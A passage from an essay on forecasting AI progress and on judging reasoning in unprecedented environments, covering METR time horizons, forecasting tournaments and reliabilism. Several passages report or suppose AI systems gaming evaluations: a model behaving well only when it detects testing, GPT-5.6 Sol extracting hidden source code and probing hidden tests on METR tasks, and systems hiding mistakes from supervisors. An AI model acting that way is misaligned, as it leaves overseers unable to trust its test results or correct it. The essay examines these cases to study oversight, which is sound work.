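When conditions changed over time, the strategy that did best was a mixed one, in which each individual sometimes learns for herself and sometimes copies. This is because population growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage that triples for nine generations and dies out in the tenth leaves no descendants, despite its high average growth. A mixed strategy loses less than pure copying just after a change and gains more than pure independent learning when conditions are stable. It can therefore replace a population made up of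 both pure types. When conditions varied only between places, the mixed strategy had no such advantage.

These results depend on the assumptions that independent learning always succeeds and that a change is no more likely just after another change than at any other time. McElreath and colleagues report that the main conclusions stay the same if learning sometimes fails. But if it nearly always fails, because feedback is missing or too slow, copiers have little to learn from others. Copying at random also does not raise the population's average fitness, because when copiers and independent learners coexist, both end up as fit as independent learners would be without copiers.

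Marewski and Hoffrage suggest specially training some people so that others have someone worth imitating. They also note that imitation can help a person stay in a group even when everyone in it is wrong, which benefits her but doesn't make her beliefs more accurate. A consensus among AI experts could persist partly for this reason.

The model also has an implication for transformative AI that McElreath and colleagues do not discuss. If the technology changed every country, company and profession at the same time, nobody would have experience that others could copy. If it reached some of them years before others, the later ones could learn from the earlier ones, as long as the same behaviour worked in both. A hospital could learn more from another hospital that had used AI doctors for five years than from a software company that had used AI programmers for ten.

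### Making mistakes visible and reversible

Marewski and Hoffrage describe two ways to make heuristics and environments match better: teach people different heuristics, or change the environment in which they use the ones they have. France's opt-out rule for organ donation changes the environment. In a new environment, nobody knows which heuristics to teach, so the most useful change may be one that lets people see their mistakes early and reverse them. This suggestion takes the programme's aim further than Marewski and Hoffrage do.

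A bank that doesn't know whether the applicants it rejects would repay could lend small amounts to a random 1% of them. It would lose some money on these loans but learn whether its lending rule was wrong, and it could stop at any time. Hogarth's physician could have tested his typhoid predictions without losing money, by washing his hands before each examination and checking whether the patients still fell ill.

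Staged deployment of AI has the same structure, though this is an interpretation and not a claim from the literature on heuristics. A developer first gives a new system to a small group, looks for problems, and then widens access. Suppose that the system has a serious fault with probability e, and that the fault would cause a loss L if everyone used the system. If a share s of users get it first, and the trial reveals the fault with probability d before anyone else does, the expected loss is

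e · L · [s + (1 − d)(1 − s)]

With s at 1% and d at 80%, this is about 21% of the expected loss from releasing the system to everyone at once. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from faults the trial misses. A smaller trial would therefore reduce the loss very little, and could increase it by making faults harder to find. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, whereas one with 30,000 users has a 95% chance.

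Some faults would show up only at full release. A trading system may work well for one firm but cause a crash when every firm uses it. An AI system might also behave well during a trial because it can tell that people are watching, which makes the trial a different environment from the one that follows. A trial is safe only if people can contain what happens in it, which OpenAI failed to do in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

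The calls in 2026 to slow AI development can be read as another attempt to change the environment, since a slower pace gives people more feedback between major changes. The regret bound gives a rough estimate of the benefit. With ten methods, halving the pace so that people get 100 rounds of feedback between changes instead of 50 lowers the bound from about 0.15 to 0.11. This improvement is modest, and it assumes that people use the extra time to check their methods. A slowdown also delays whatever good the technology would do, and it provides no feedback on problems that appear only in more advanced systems.

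Above all, changing the environment requires power over it. A company can release its own systems in stages, but it can't make its competitors do the same. It may also lose the ability to reverse a decision once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on a system and can't easily switch it off.

### What each proposal needs

| Proposal | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-induction | Repeated feedback and at least one good method in the pool | One-off decisions, frequent changes, mistakes too costly to survive |
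| Robust satisficing | A list of scenarios and a standard for "good enough" | Futures that are not on the list |
| Learning from others | People who have already learned under the new conditions | Changes that reach everyone at once |
| Changing the environment | Control over the pace of change and the means to reverse it | Faults that appear only at full scale, competitors who don't cooperate |

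Before a transition begins, nobody has feedback from the new environment or experience of living in it, so people can only list scenarios and use whatever control they have. Control is especially valuable then because it can produce the feedback and experience that the other methods need. A hospital that first tries an AI system on one ward will get results it can use to compare its methods, and staff on the other wards will have colleagues to copy. But the hospital still needs to list what could go wrong beforehand to decide which mistakes to look for on that ward.

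## Checking rules of thumb against the record of AI forecasts

Before the hospital can list what might go wrong on its trial ward, its staff need some idea of what AI systems will be able to do next year. Most people get such an idea from one of four rules of thumb. They expect little change, extend the recent trend, trust the typical expert, or reason from a detailed scenario. People have used all four to forecast AI, and some of the outcomes are now known. These forecasts are out-of-population tests of the rules, because they run forward through a period when AI changed a great deal. Sorting the forecasts under the four rules is an interpretation, since the people who made and scored them mostly did not describe them that way.

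### Older predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed earlier forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the field's early successes would not continue, and he was largely right about the methods of his time. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Volunteers judged that about half had come true, while Kurzweil put the figure at 86%.

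Armstrong and colleagues also examined dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and judge AI timelines poorly.

This verdict is fair for those predictions, but famous predictions are not a random sample, because bold ones are more likely to become famous. Concluding that AI always arrives later than people say was also risky, because anyone who had done so by 2014 would have been badly prepared for the next ten years.

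### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked through four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

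By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
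| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Faster-than-expected improvement in language models would explain all four surprises, so the surprises are not independent pieces of evidence.

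The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

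The institute also scored two of the rules of thumb directly, using one algorithm that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either algorithm. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median was better than predicting no change, but not that it was better than extending the trend. The institute attributes the algorithms' performance to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

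That explanation limits what we can conclude about AI from the result. "No change" does well on the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but it would have done badly on MATH, where scores rose far more than most participants thought likely. Someone who chose the rule for its average performance over 38 questions would have applied it to AI benchmarks, where it was probably the worst of the four rules.

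### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey lets us compare "no change" with a group median on AI questions alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports what 421 people expected by the end of 2025. The starting values in the table include any jump from OpenAI's o3 model and are also the "no change" forecasts.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
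| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
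| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median beat "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. It lost on public concern, which hardly moved.

Extending the trend would have underestimated revenue. Many respondents reasoned that revenue had been growing two to three times a year. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8 times. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and "much too bearish" about revenue, and noted that people usually expect the reverse.

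Most of these forecasters had come to the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, so they were not typical experts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These participants did no better on the survey's questions than those who expected such machines later, even though a year of rapid progress should favor people who expect it. Predicting the next year's benchmarks correctly apparently did not depend on having the right view of the next decade.

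### The expert panel

The closest thing to an official expert median comes from a three-year panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute later revised that first report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question that asked forecasters to predict the panel's own later judgement.

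In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

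The forecast did miss, but the percentages make the miss look larger than it was. According to a note beneath the post, the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, with no single model solving more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more problems than all the earlier models combined.

Panelists did better in the spring of 2026, when they forecast the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI system completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, a few days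 before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was close to the forecasts, but it came more than seven months before the end of the year, and a higher value by then could make them too low.

The experts seem to have extended a trend, but not for long. If the horizon doubles every seven months, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours at the end of December. Asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. At the same seven-month pace, it would grow from 1.5 to eight hours by the autumn of 2027, or by early 2027 starting from the Mythos value. So "trust the expert median" and "extend the trend" led to the same forecast for 2026 but different forecasts for later years. The later dates could still be right if the trend ends.

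### One trend, worked through

These horizons come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. Then it runs each AI system on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple notation, the curve is

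p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the system's chance of success, and k measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the system works alone. One of the method's main authors corrected this misreading in a post for METR (2026). AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The horizon also does not mean that the system can do half of anyone's two-hour jobs, because the tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the systems with someone new to a project.

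METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) made the trend well known, reporting that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Suppose someone wanted to use this trend in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives that model a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 was released nine months after it.

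"No change" predicts 60 minutes for the later model. With a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, the trend predicts

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

and the measured value was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Extending the trend was therefore much better than expecting no change, and still too low by half.

It is less clear that the seven-month trend had failed, because the 60-minute starting estimate also had an interval, from 32 to 106 minutes. If the true value was 106 minutes, the same doubling time gives about 264 minutes, well inside the interval for Opus 4.5. This is only a rough check, because the two models faced many of the same tasks, so the errors in their measurements are probably related.

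In March 2026 METR also found a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on large values like the one in ridge regression, and fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The website Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected value for Opus 4.5, from METR's data file, as 294 minutes (about 4.9 hours), with an interval from 162 to 624 minutes. The correction doesn't change the order of the two rules. Other modelling choices matter more for the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that allowing for errors in the assumed task lengths could lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by another 25% to 40%.

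### Why the faster trend needs new data

METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of about 89 days for models released since 2024. At that rate, 60 minutes grows to about 508 minutes over the same nine months. This is within the interval for Opus 4.5, so it may seem that an alert enough forecaster could have got it right.

But Opus 4.5 is one of the models METR used to calculate the 89 days, and a rule fitted to an outcome has not predicted it. A curve of degree 12 can likewise fit a few cold days in London and still be bad at forecasting the weather. The 2025 paper had mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says that this faster trend rested on six data points. Relying on it in early 2025 would have been a reasonable gamble, with much less evidence behind it than the seven-month trend had.

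The estimate also depends on the tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because old models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher. Although the models had not changed, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Models that came out after January 2026 are a fairer test. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from 4.9 hours, the 207-day trend predicts about 6 hours and the 89-day trend about 9. Metavert reports a measured value of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 that includes both predictions. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and put it at 16 hours or more. The slower trend predicts about 8.5 hours for that date and the faster one about 18.

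So the first fair tests favour the faster trend, though they rest on one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar result for a METR researcher's forecasts for the end of 2026. The older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by December, and within about a month the researcher's forecasts for software already seemed "much too conservative". The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data can't yet separate rival growth curves at all, which seems right for predictions beyond the next year.

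### When nobody can score the answer

By then, METR was running out of hard tasks for its tests. METR wrote in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that it had to build much longer ones. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR calls all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

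The next measurement had a different problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

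| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It thinks, based on other evidence, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best competing models.

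Which rule looks more accurate depends on how cheating attempts are scored. Seven months after Opus 4.5, the trend with a 207-day doubling time predicts a time horizon of about 10 hours, and the trend with an 89-day doubling time predicts about 26. If cheating counts as failure, the slower trend looks almost exactly right. If those attempts are left out, both trends look much too slow. Even a forecaster who understood AI progress perfectly in January would have had no way to know which number METR would report.

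Cheating also changes the environment, and earlier scores gave little warning of it. The horizon is a useful summary as long as systems pass tests by doing the tasks. Once they find other ways to pass, the same score may no longer show that they did the tasks, much as the network that was supposed to detect pneumonia relied on the hospital marker instead.

People can also disagree about an outcome when the score isn't in doubt. In 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* seemed to settle the matter in Cowen's favor. But the institute had last collected superforecasters'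 predictions in 2024 and relied on a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat. A new round with human forecasters would be the obvious way to find out.

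### Reasoning from a scenario

Most of the errors so far were underestimates, but *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published it in April 2025 with many concrete predictions. In early 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take a little over three years.

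The authors graded their own work, and an average over different measures depends on how they are weighted. Still, they reported a result that counts against their scenario, and they had volunteered predictions that anyone could check. Some measures lagged, but one of the graders wrote in a discussion at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The authors did not take the grading as a reason to expect a long delay, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

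Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true, just as Linda is less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This makes a detailed scenario weaker as a forecast. Lifland accepted this in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is also valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. The details make a scenario easy to grade and may help people notice possibilities they would otherwise miss, but neither benefit is a reason to adopt the scenario's dates.

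Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right and lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. He also expected a growth in AI propaganda that did not happen. This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast. But people remember this scenario because it did well and have forgotten many others, so its success is weak evidence for the method.

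Plenty of less careful predictions also overestimated the pace of AI progress, and *2025 in AI predictions* collects some of them. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the post rates as mostly false. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and none did.

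### Firms were slower than the models

The trend rule also predicted too much change in the number of American firms that use AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. A straight line through these two points leads to about 7.8% by September 2024. The firms' own plans were more modest and implied about 6.6% by early autumn. The actual share that autumn was about 6%, so "no change" from February did as well as the firms' own plans and much better than the straight line. It took until the middle of 2025 to reach about 9%. (The Bureau later broadened the question, so newer figures do not continue this series.)

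This is the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect between a capability and its use. It doesn't conflict with the growth in revenue, because a small share of firms can spend much more each year, and consumers pay too. But it means no single rule suits every measure of AI progress. In this record, expecting little change worked for public concern and for the number of firms using AI, while extending the trend worked better for task horizons but underestimated revenue. A hospital manager who wants to predict how many other hospitals will use AI next year should probably start from this year's share. To predict what next year's systems can do, the manager would do better to start from the trend and plan for the possibility that progress will be faster.

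### Catastrophe and society after the transition

Apart from the older predictions and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, the forecasts scored so far looked about three years ahead at most, and almost all of them concerned things that people already measured. The forecasts that matter most for planning are harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of the same panel in May and June, found that experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. Nobody can check that forecast for years unless the event comes early.

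People could learn little from one event about who had judged the risk well. If the event happens, the evidence favors a forecaster who gave it 60% over one who gave it 40% by a ratio of only 3 to 2. Forecasters can make up for this on benchmarks by answering many questions. But there won't be many separate transitions to transformative AI to average over, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

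The institute looked in the 2022 tournament for a link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks, which might have helped show whose views on catastrophe to trust. The correlations were all close to zero. This could mean that short-run forecasting and judging long-term risks are unrelated skills, but the same result would also be likely if 38 questions, only some of them about AI, were too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

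A further problem with forecasts about society after transformative AI is that the quantities being forecast may no longer mean what they mean now. The tournament also included a question about labour-force participation in rich countries in 2030. Today a low figure suggests that people can't find work or have retired. If AI systems did most of the work and people lived well on the proceeds, the same figure could be a sign of success, and a forecaster who predicted it correctly might still be entirely wrong about how people would live.

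## Judging a reasoner whose environment has no precedent

Nobody can yet score forecasts about life after transformative AI, but people already have to decide whose reasoning about it to trust. Even knowing the outcome wouldn't fully settle that, because luck can make a careless forecaster right or a careful one wrong. Philosophers disagree about what to look at instead. Reliabilists ask how often a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, while responsibilists ask how carefully a person inquires.

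### Reliabilism and ignored evidence

In 1979 Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, explains that this was a radical idea because it makes justification depend on facts that the believer may be unable to check by reflection alone. Eyesight produces justified beliefs in a world like ours, but it wouldn't in a world full of mirages, even if people there reasoned exactly as we do.

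Like this view, ecological rationality judges reasoning by its results, but the two conflict over take-the-best. Goldman's examples of unreliable processes include wishful thinking, guesswork and failing to take account of all one's relevant evidence, and take-the-best ignores evidence by design. Dusi considers someone who uses it to decide which of two companies is more creditworthy. By Goldman's list, this person reasons badly in every environment, whereas Gigerenzer would approve of the reasoning wherever take-the-best does better than the alternatives.

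The clash is smaller than it looks, because Goldman could drop one example from his list without changing his definition. Dusi also accepts that people should use all the evidence under risk, where they know the probabilities. The more serious problem is that the definition does not specify in which environments a process has to yield true beliefs.

### Adding the environment

Dusi begins his repair of reliabilism by distinguishing being more accurate than a rival from being reliable. Suppose one strategy yields true beliefs 30% of the time and its rival 20%. The first is ecologically rational by Brighton and Todd's definition, but Dusi thinks nobody would call such an inaccurate strategy rational. He concludes that the definition tacitly requires a minimum accuracy, probably well above 50%. In support, he notes that no heuristic proposed in the literature has an average accuracy below 50%.

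That threshold suits questions with two possible answers. A forecaster who predicts which of ten companies will have the next serious AI accident and is right 30% of the time does three times as well as chance. She shouldn't believe any single answer outright, but a safety inspector could sensibly use her method to decide which company to visit. Dusi limits his argument to beliefs, which matters here because someone who has to act may reasonably use the best of several poor methods without believing its answers.

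Reliabilists could already restrict where a process must succeed by requiring reliability only under normal conditions. In an example from Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, a man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer, and a guardian angel secretly adjusts the room to match. All his beliefs about the temperature are true, yet they don't seem rational. The restriction explains why, since under normal conditions he would have no angel and would usually be wrong.

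Dusi argues that this restriction doesn't help with take-the-best. The rule's accuracy changes between an environment where one cue outweighs all the lesser ones together and an environment where it doesn't, but nobody has tampered with anything in either. Both are fair places to use the rule. He therefore keeps the requirement of normal conditions and adds the environment, so that a process counts as rational in an environment E exactly when it would be reliable there under normal conditions. In symbols, with T for the share of true beliefs that M yields in E when nothing interferes, and t for the minimum share, M is rational in E when

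T(M, E) > t

Unlike Brighton and Todd's definition, this one contains no rival method.

Dusi then concludes that take-the-best is irrational where lesser cues can outweigh the best one, because it is unreliable there. This doesn't follow, since a method can be less accurate than a rival and still be right most of the time. If the weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 discussed earlier give the true ranking and all pairs are equally common, lesser cues can outweigh the best one, but take-the-best is still right in 112 of the 115 pairs that have a right answer, or 97%. To apply the principle, someone therefore needs to know how accurate a method is in E, not just which method is most accurate there.

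### An environment nobody has visited

Dusi expects anyone who applies his principle to use knowledge of where a strategy performs well. Nobody knows which strategies perform well in a world where AI systems do most AI research, so applying the principle there goes beyond his paper.

There may be a fact about how often a given method would yield true beliefs in that world, but nobody has measured that frequency, so nobody can tell whether it exceeds t. Under the principle, we know what would make the method rational but can't find out whether it is. We can establish only a conditional statement in advance, such as that a supervisor's method will be reliable if safety tests keep predicting behaviour as well as they do now. How far to trust the method then depends on how likely that condition is to hold.

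The phrase "under normal conditions" causes a further difficulty. Dusi considers conditions abnormal when something has interfered with a process, as the guardian angel does. An AI system that hides its mistakes from its supervisor also interferes. If we count this interference as abnormal, the supervisor's trust in what she sees remains rational however often the system misleads her, because she would be right if it didn't. If we count it as part of the environment, her trust becomes irrational once such deception is common. The second reading is more useful for deciding whether human supervision will work, since coping with misleading systems is part of a supervisor's job.

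### One forecaster, three verdicts

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks which cases determine how reliable a process is. They could be all actual cases, cases in other possible worlds as well, or a much smaller set. For someone facing a new environment, the main options are cases from the environment she knows, from the one she will actually meet, or from a range of those she might meet.

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether new AI systems will cause a serious accident in their first year of use. She relies on the developers' safety tests, and so far 84% of her predictions have been right. If the next generation of systems is no better than the present one at telling a test from real use, her accuracy stays at 84%. It falls to 60% if some of the new systems can tell the difference, and to 30% if most can.

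Her method is reliable if we judge it by the familiar environment. It is unreliable if we judge it by the actual one and most of the next systems do recognise tests. If we judge it by the range, the verdict depends on how we combine the three possibilities. *The reliability problem for reliabilism* (Frise, 2017) mentions three ways of doing this. We could require the method to be accurate enough in most of the possible environments, in every one, or on average when we pool all its results. With a threshold of 50%, the forecaster's method passes in two of the three environments and has a pooled accuracy of 58%, if each possibility counts equally. So it is reliable on the first and third readings and unreliable on the second. With a threshold of 70%, it is unreliable on all three.

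Many philosophers would defend the forecaster by comparing her to Renée, a character Beddor uses to describe a problem for reliabilism. A demon gives Renée the experiences of an ordinary life, so her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Most people still feel that these beliefs are justified, because she responds to her experiences just as we respond to ours. If AI systems began to recognise tests without leaving any sign of it, the forecaster's position would be similar. But the forecaster has had warnings that Renée never gets, such as the model that cheated on METR's tests in June 2026.

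Reliabilists have tried to accommodate Renée by changing the world in which they measure reliability. In 1986, Goldman proposed measuring it in "normal worlds", which fit our general beliefs about the world. Beddor reports several objections, including that this makes the verdict depend on what people believe. That objection is especially serious for AI risk. Two people who disagree about whether advanced systems will deceive people would each judge her own method by worlds that fit her own belief, and both methods could count as reliable.

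Another proposal, attributor reliabilism, judges reliability in the world of whoever is giving the verdict. If we extend it from worlds to periods, a person in 2026 could truthfully call the forecaster justified, and a person in 2040 could truthfully call her unjustified for the same belief. That may describe how people talk about their predecessors, but it doesn't help anyone in 2026 decide whether to rely on her. Of the three bases, only the range of possible environments is usable for that decision. However, someone has to choose the possibilities and their weights, and splitting one possibility into several can reverse the result, as it did for robust plans.

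### Reliability at different times

People who agree to judge a process's reliability by its results in the actual world must still decide which years count. Frise gives the example of storm forecasting, which became more accurate with better instruments and may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. He examines five accounts of how a process's results at different times could determine whether it is reliable.

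To see how much they differ, suppose people apply a rule 100 times a year. It is right 90% of the time for ten years. Then the environment changes, and the rule is right 20% of the time for the next twenty years, after which people give it up. The table uses a threshold of just over half, as Frise does.

| Account | Results that count | Year 5 | Year 15 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | All those so far | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (67%) | Unreliable (48%) |
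| Proximate | Those near the time in question | Reliable (90%) | Unreliable (20%) | Unreliable (20%) |
| Period | Those in one fixed period, here years 1 to 10 | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (90%) |
| Opportune | All those up to one fixed date, here the end of year 30 | Unreliable (43%) | Unreliable (43%) | Unreliable (43%) |
| Enduring | The running total, which must never drop too low | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

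On the opportune and enduring accounts, failures that begin years later make the rule unreliable in year 5, even though it is right nine times out of ten that year. On the historical account, the rule still counts as reliable for more than thirteen years after it has stopped working. The proximate account comes closest to what a user of the rule would want to know, but it depends on the results near a given time, and some of those come in only afterward.

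Frise argues that none of the accounts is satisfactory. If a process is close to the reliability threshold, a single true or false belief decides whether everything it produces is justified. He also objects to making justification depend on reliability over the whole future. We are confident that perception justifies beliefs, so on that view we could deduce that people will never spend most of their time in machines that feed them false experiences. Nobody can learn this just by thinking about justification. By the same faulty reasoning, a forecaster could infer from her confidence in her method that AI will never undermine it.

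Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, replies that reliabilists have principled and reasonable ways to choose the period over which reliability is measured. He thinks the versions of Frise's argument that this reply doesn't answer rest on controversial premises, some of which only repeat older disputes. Tolly may be right that the choice of period is no new reason to reject reliabilism as a theory, but this doesn't help the forecaster much. To apply an account that counts future results, she needs outcomes she doesn't have. Under an account that leaves them out, a method can still qualify as reliable after it has begun to fail.

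Process reliabilism also does not, by itself, determine which belief about AI risk an undecided person would be justified in adopting. Frise points out in *Upping the Ex Ante Problem for Reliabilism* that it is a theory about beliefs people already hold. Many reliabilists have extended it to cover beliefs not yet formed, but Frise argues that their main way of doing so fails.

### Responsible inquiry

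A person may also deserve no credit when their method succeeds. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm*, imagine an engineer who gives robots simple rules for surviving on a distant planet. If the rules work, it is because the engineer understood the planet, and the robots can follow them blindly. They say something similar about people, whose inherited heuristics work because natural selection fitted them to past environments. Natural selection could not have fitted anyone to transformative AI. If an inherited rule of thumb works there, it will be by coincidence, unless somebody has checked, as the engineer did, what the rule needs in order to work.

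Responsibilists look at whether a reasoner does this kind of work, which they can judge before the outcome is known. In a famous forerunner of this view, an 1877 essay, the mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held that the man would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had.

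Lorraine Code developed the approach in *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987). She held that people have choices about how they come to know things and are answerable for those choices. One of her cases is the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse, a careful observer of sea life and a devout Christian. When fossils seemed much older than the Bible allowed, Gosse proposed that God had created the Earth with the fossils already in it. Careful observation could not correct this belief, because no fossil could count against it.

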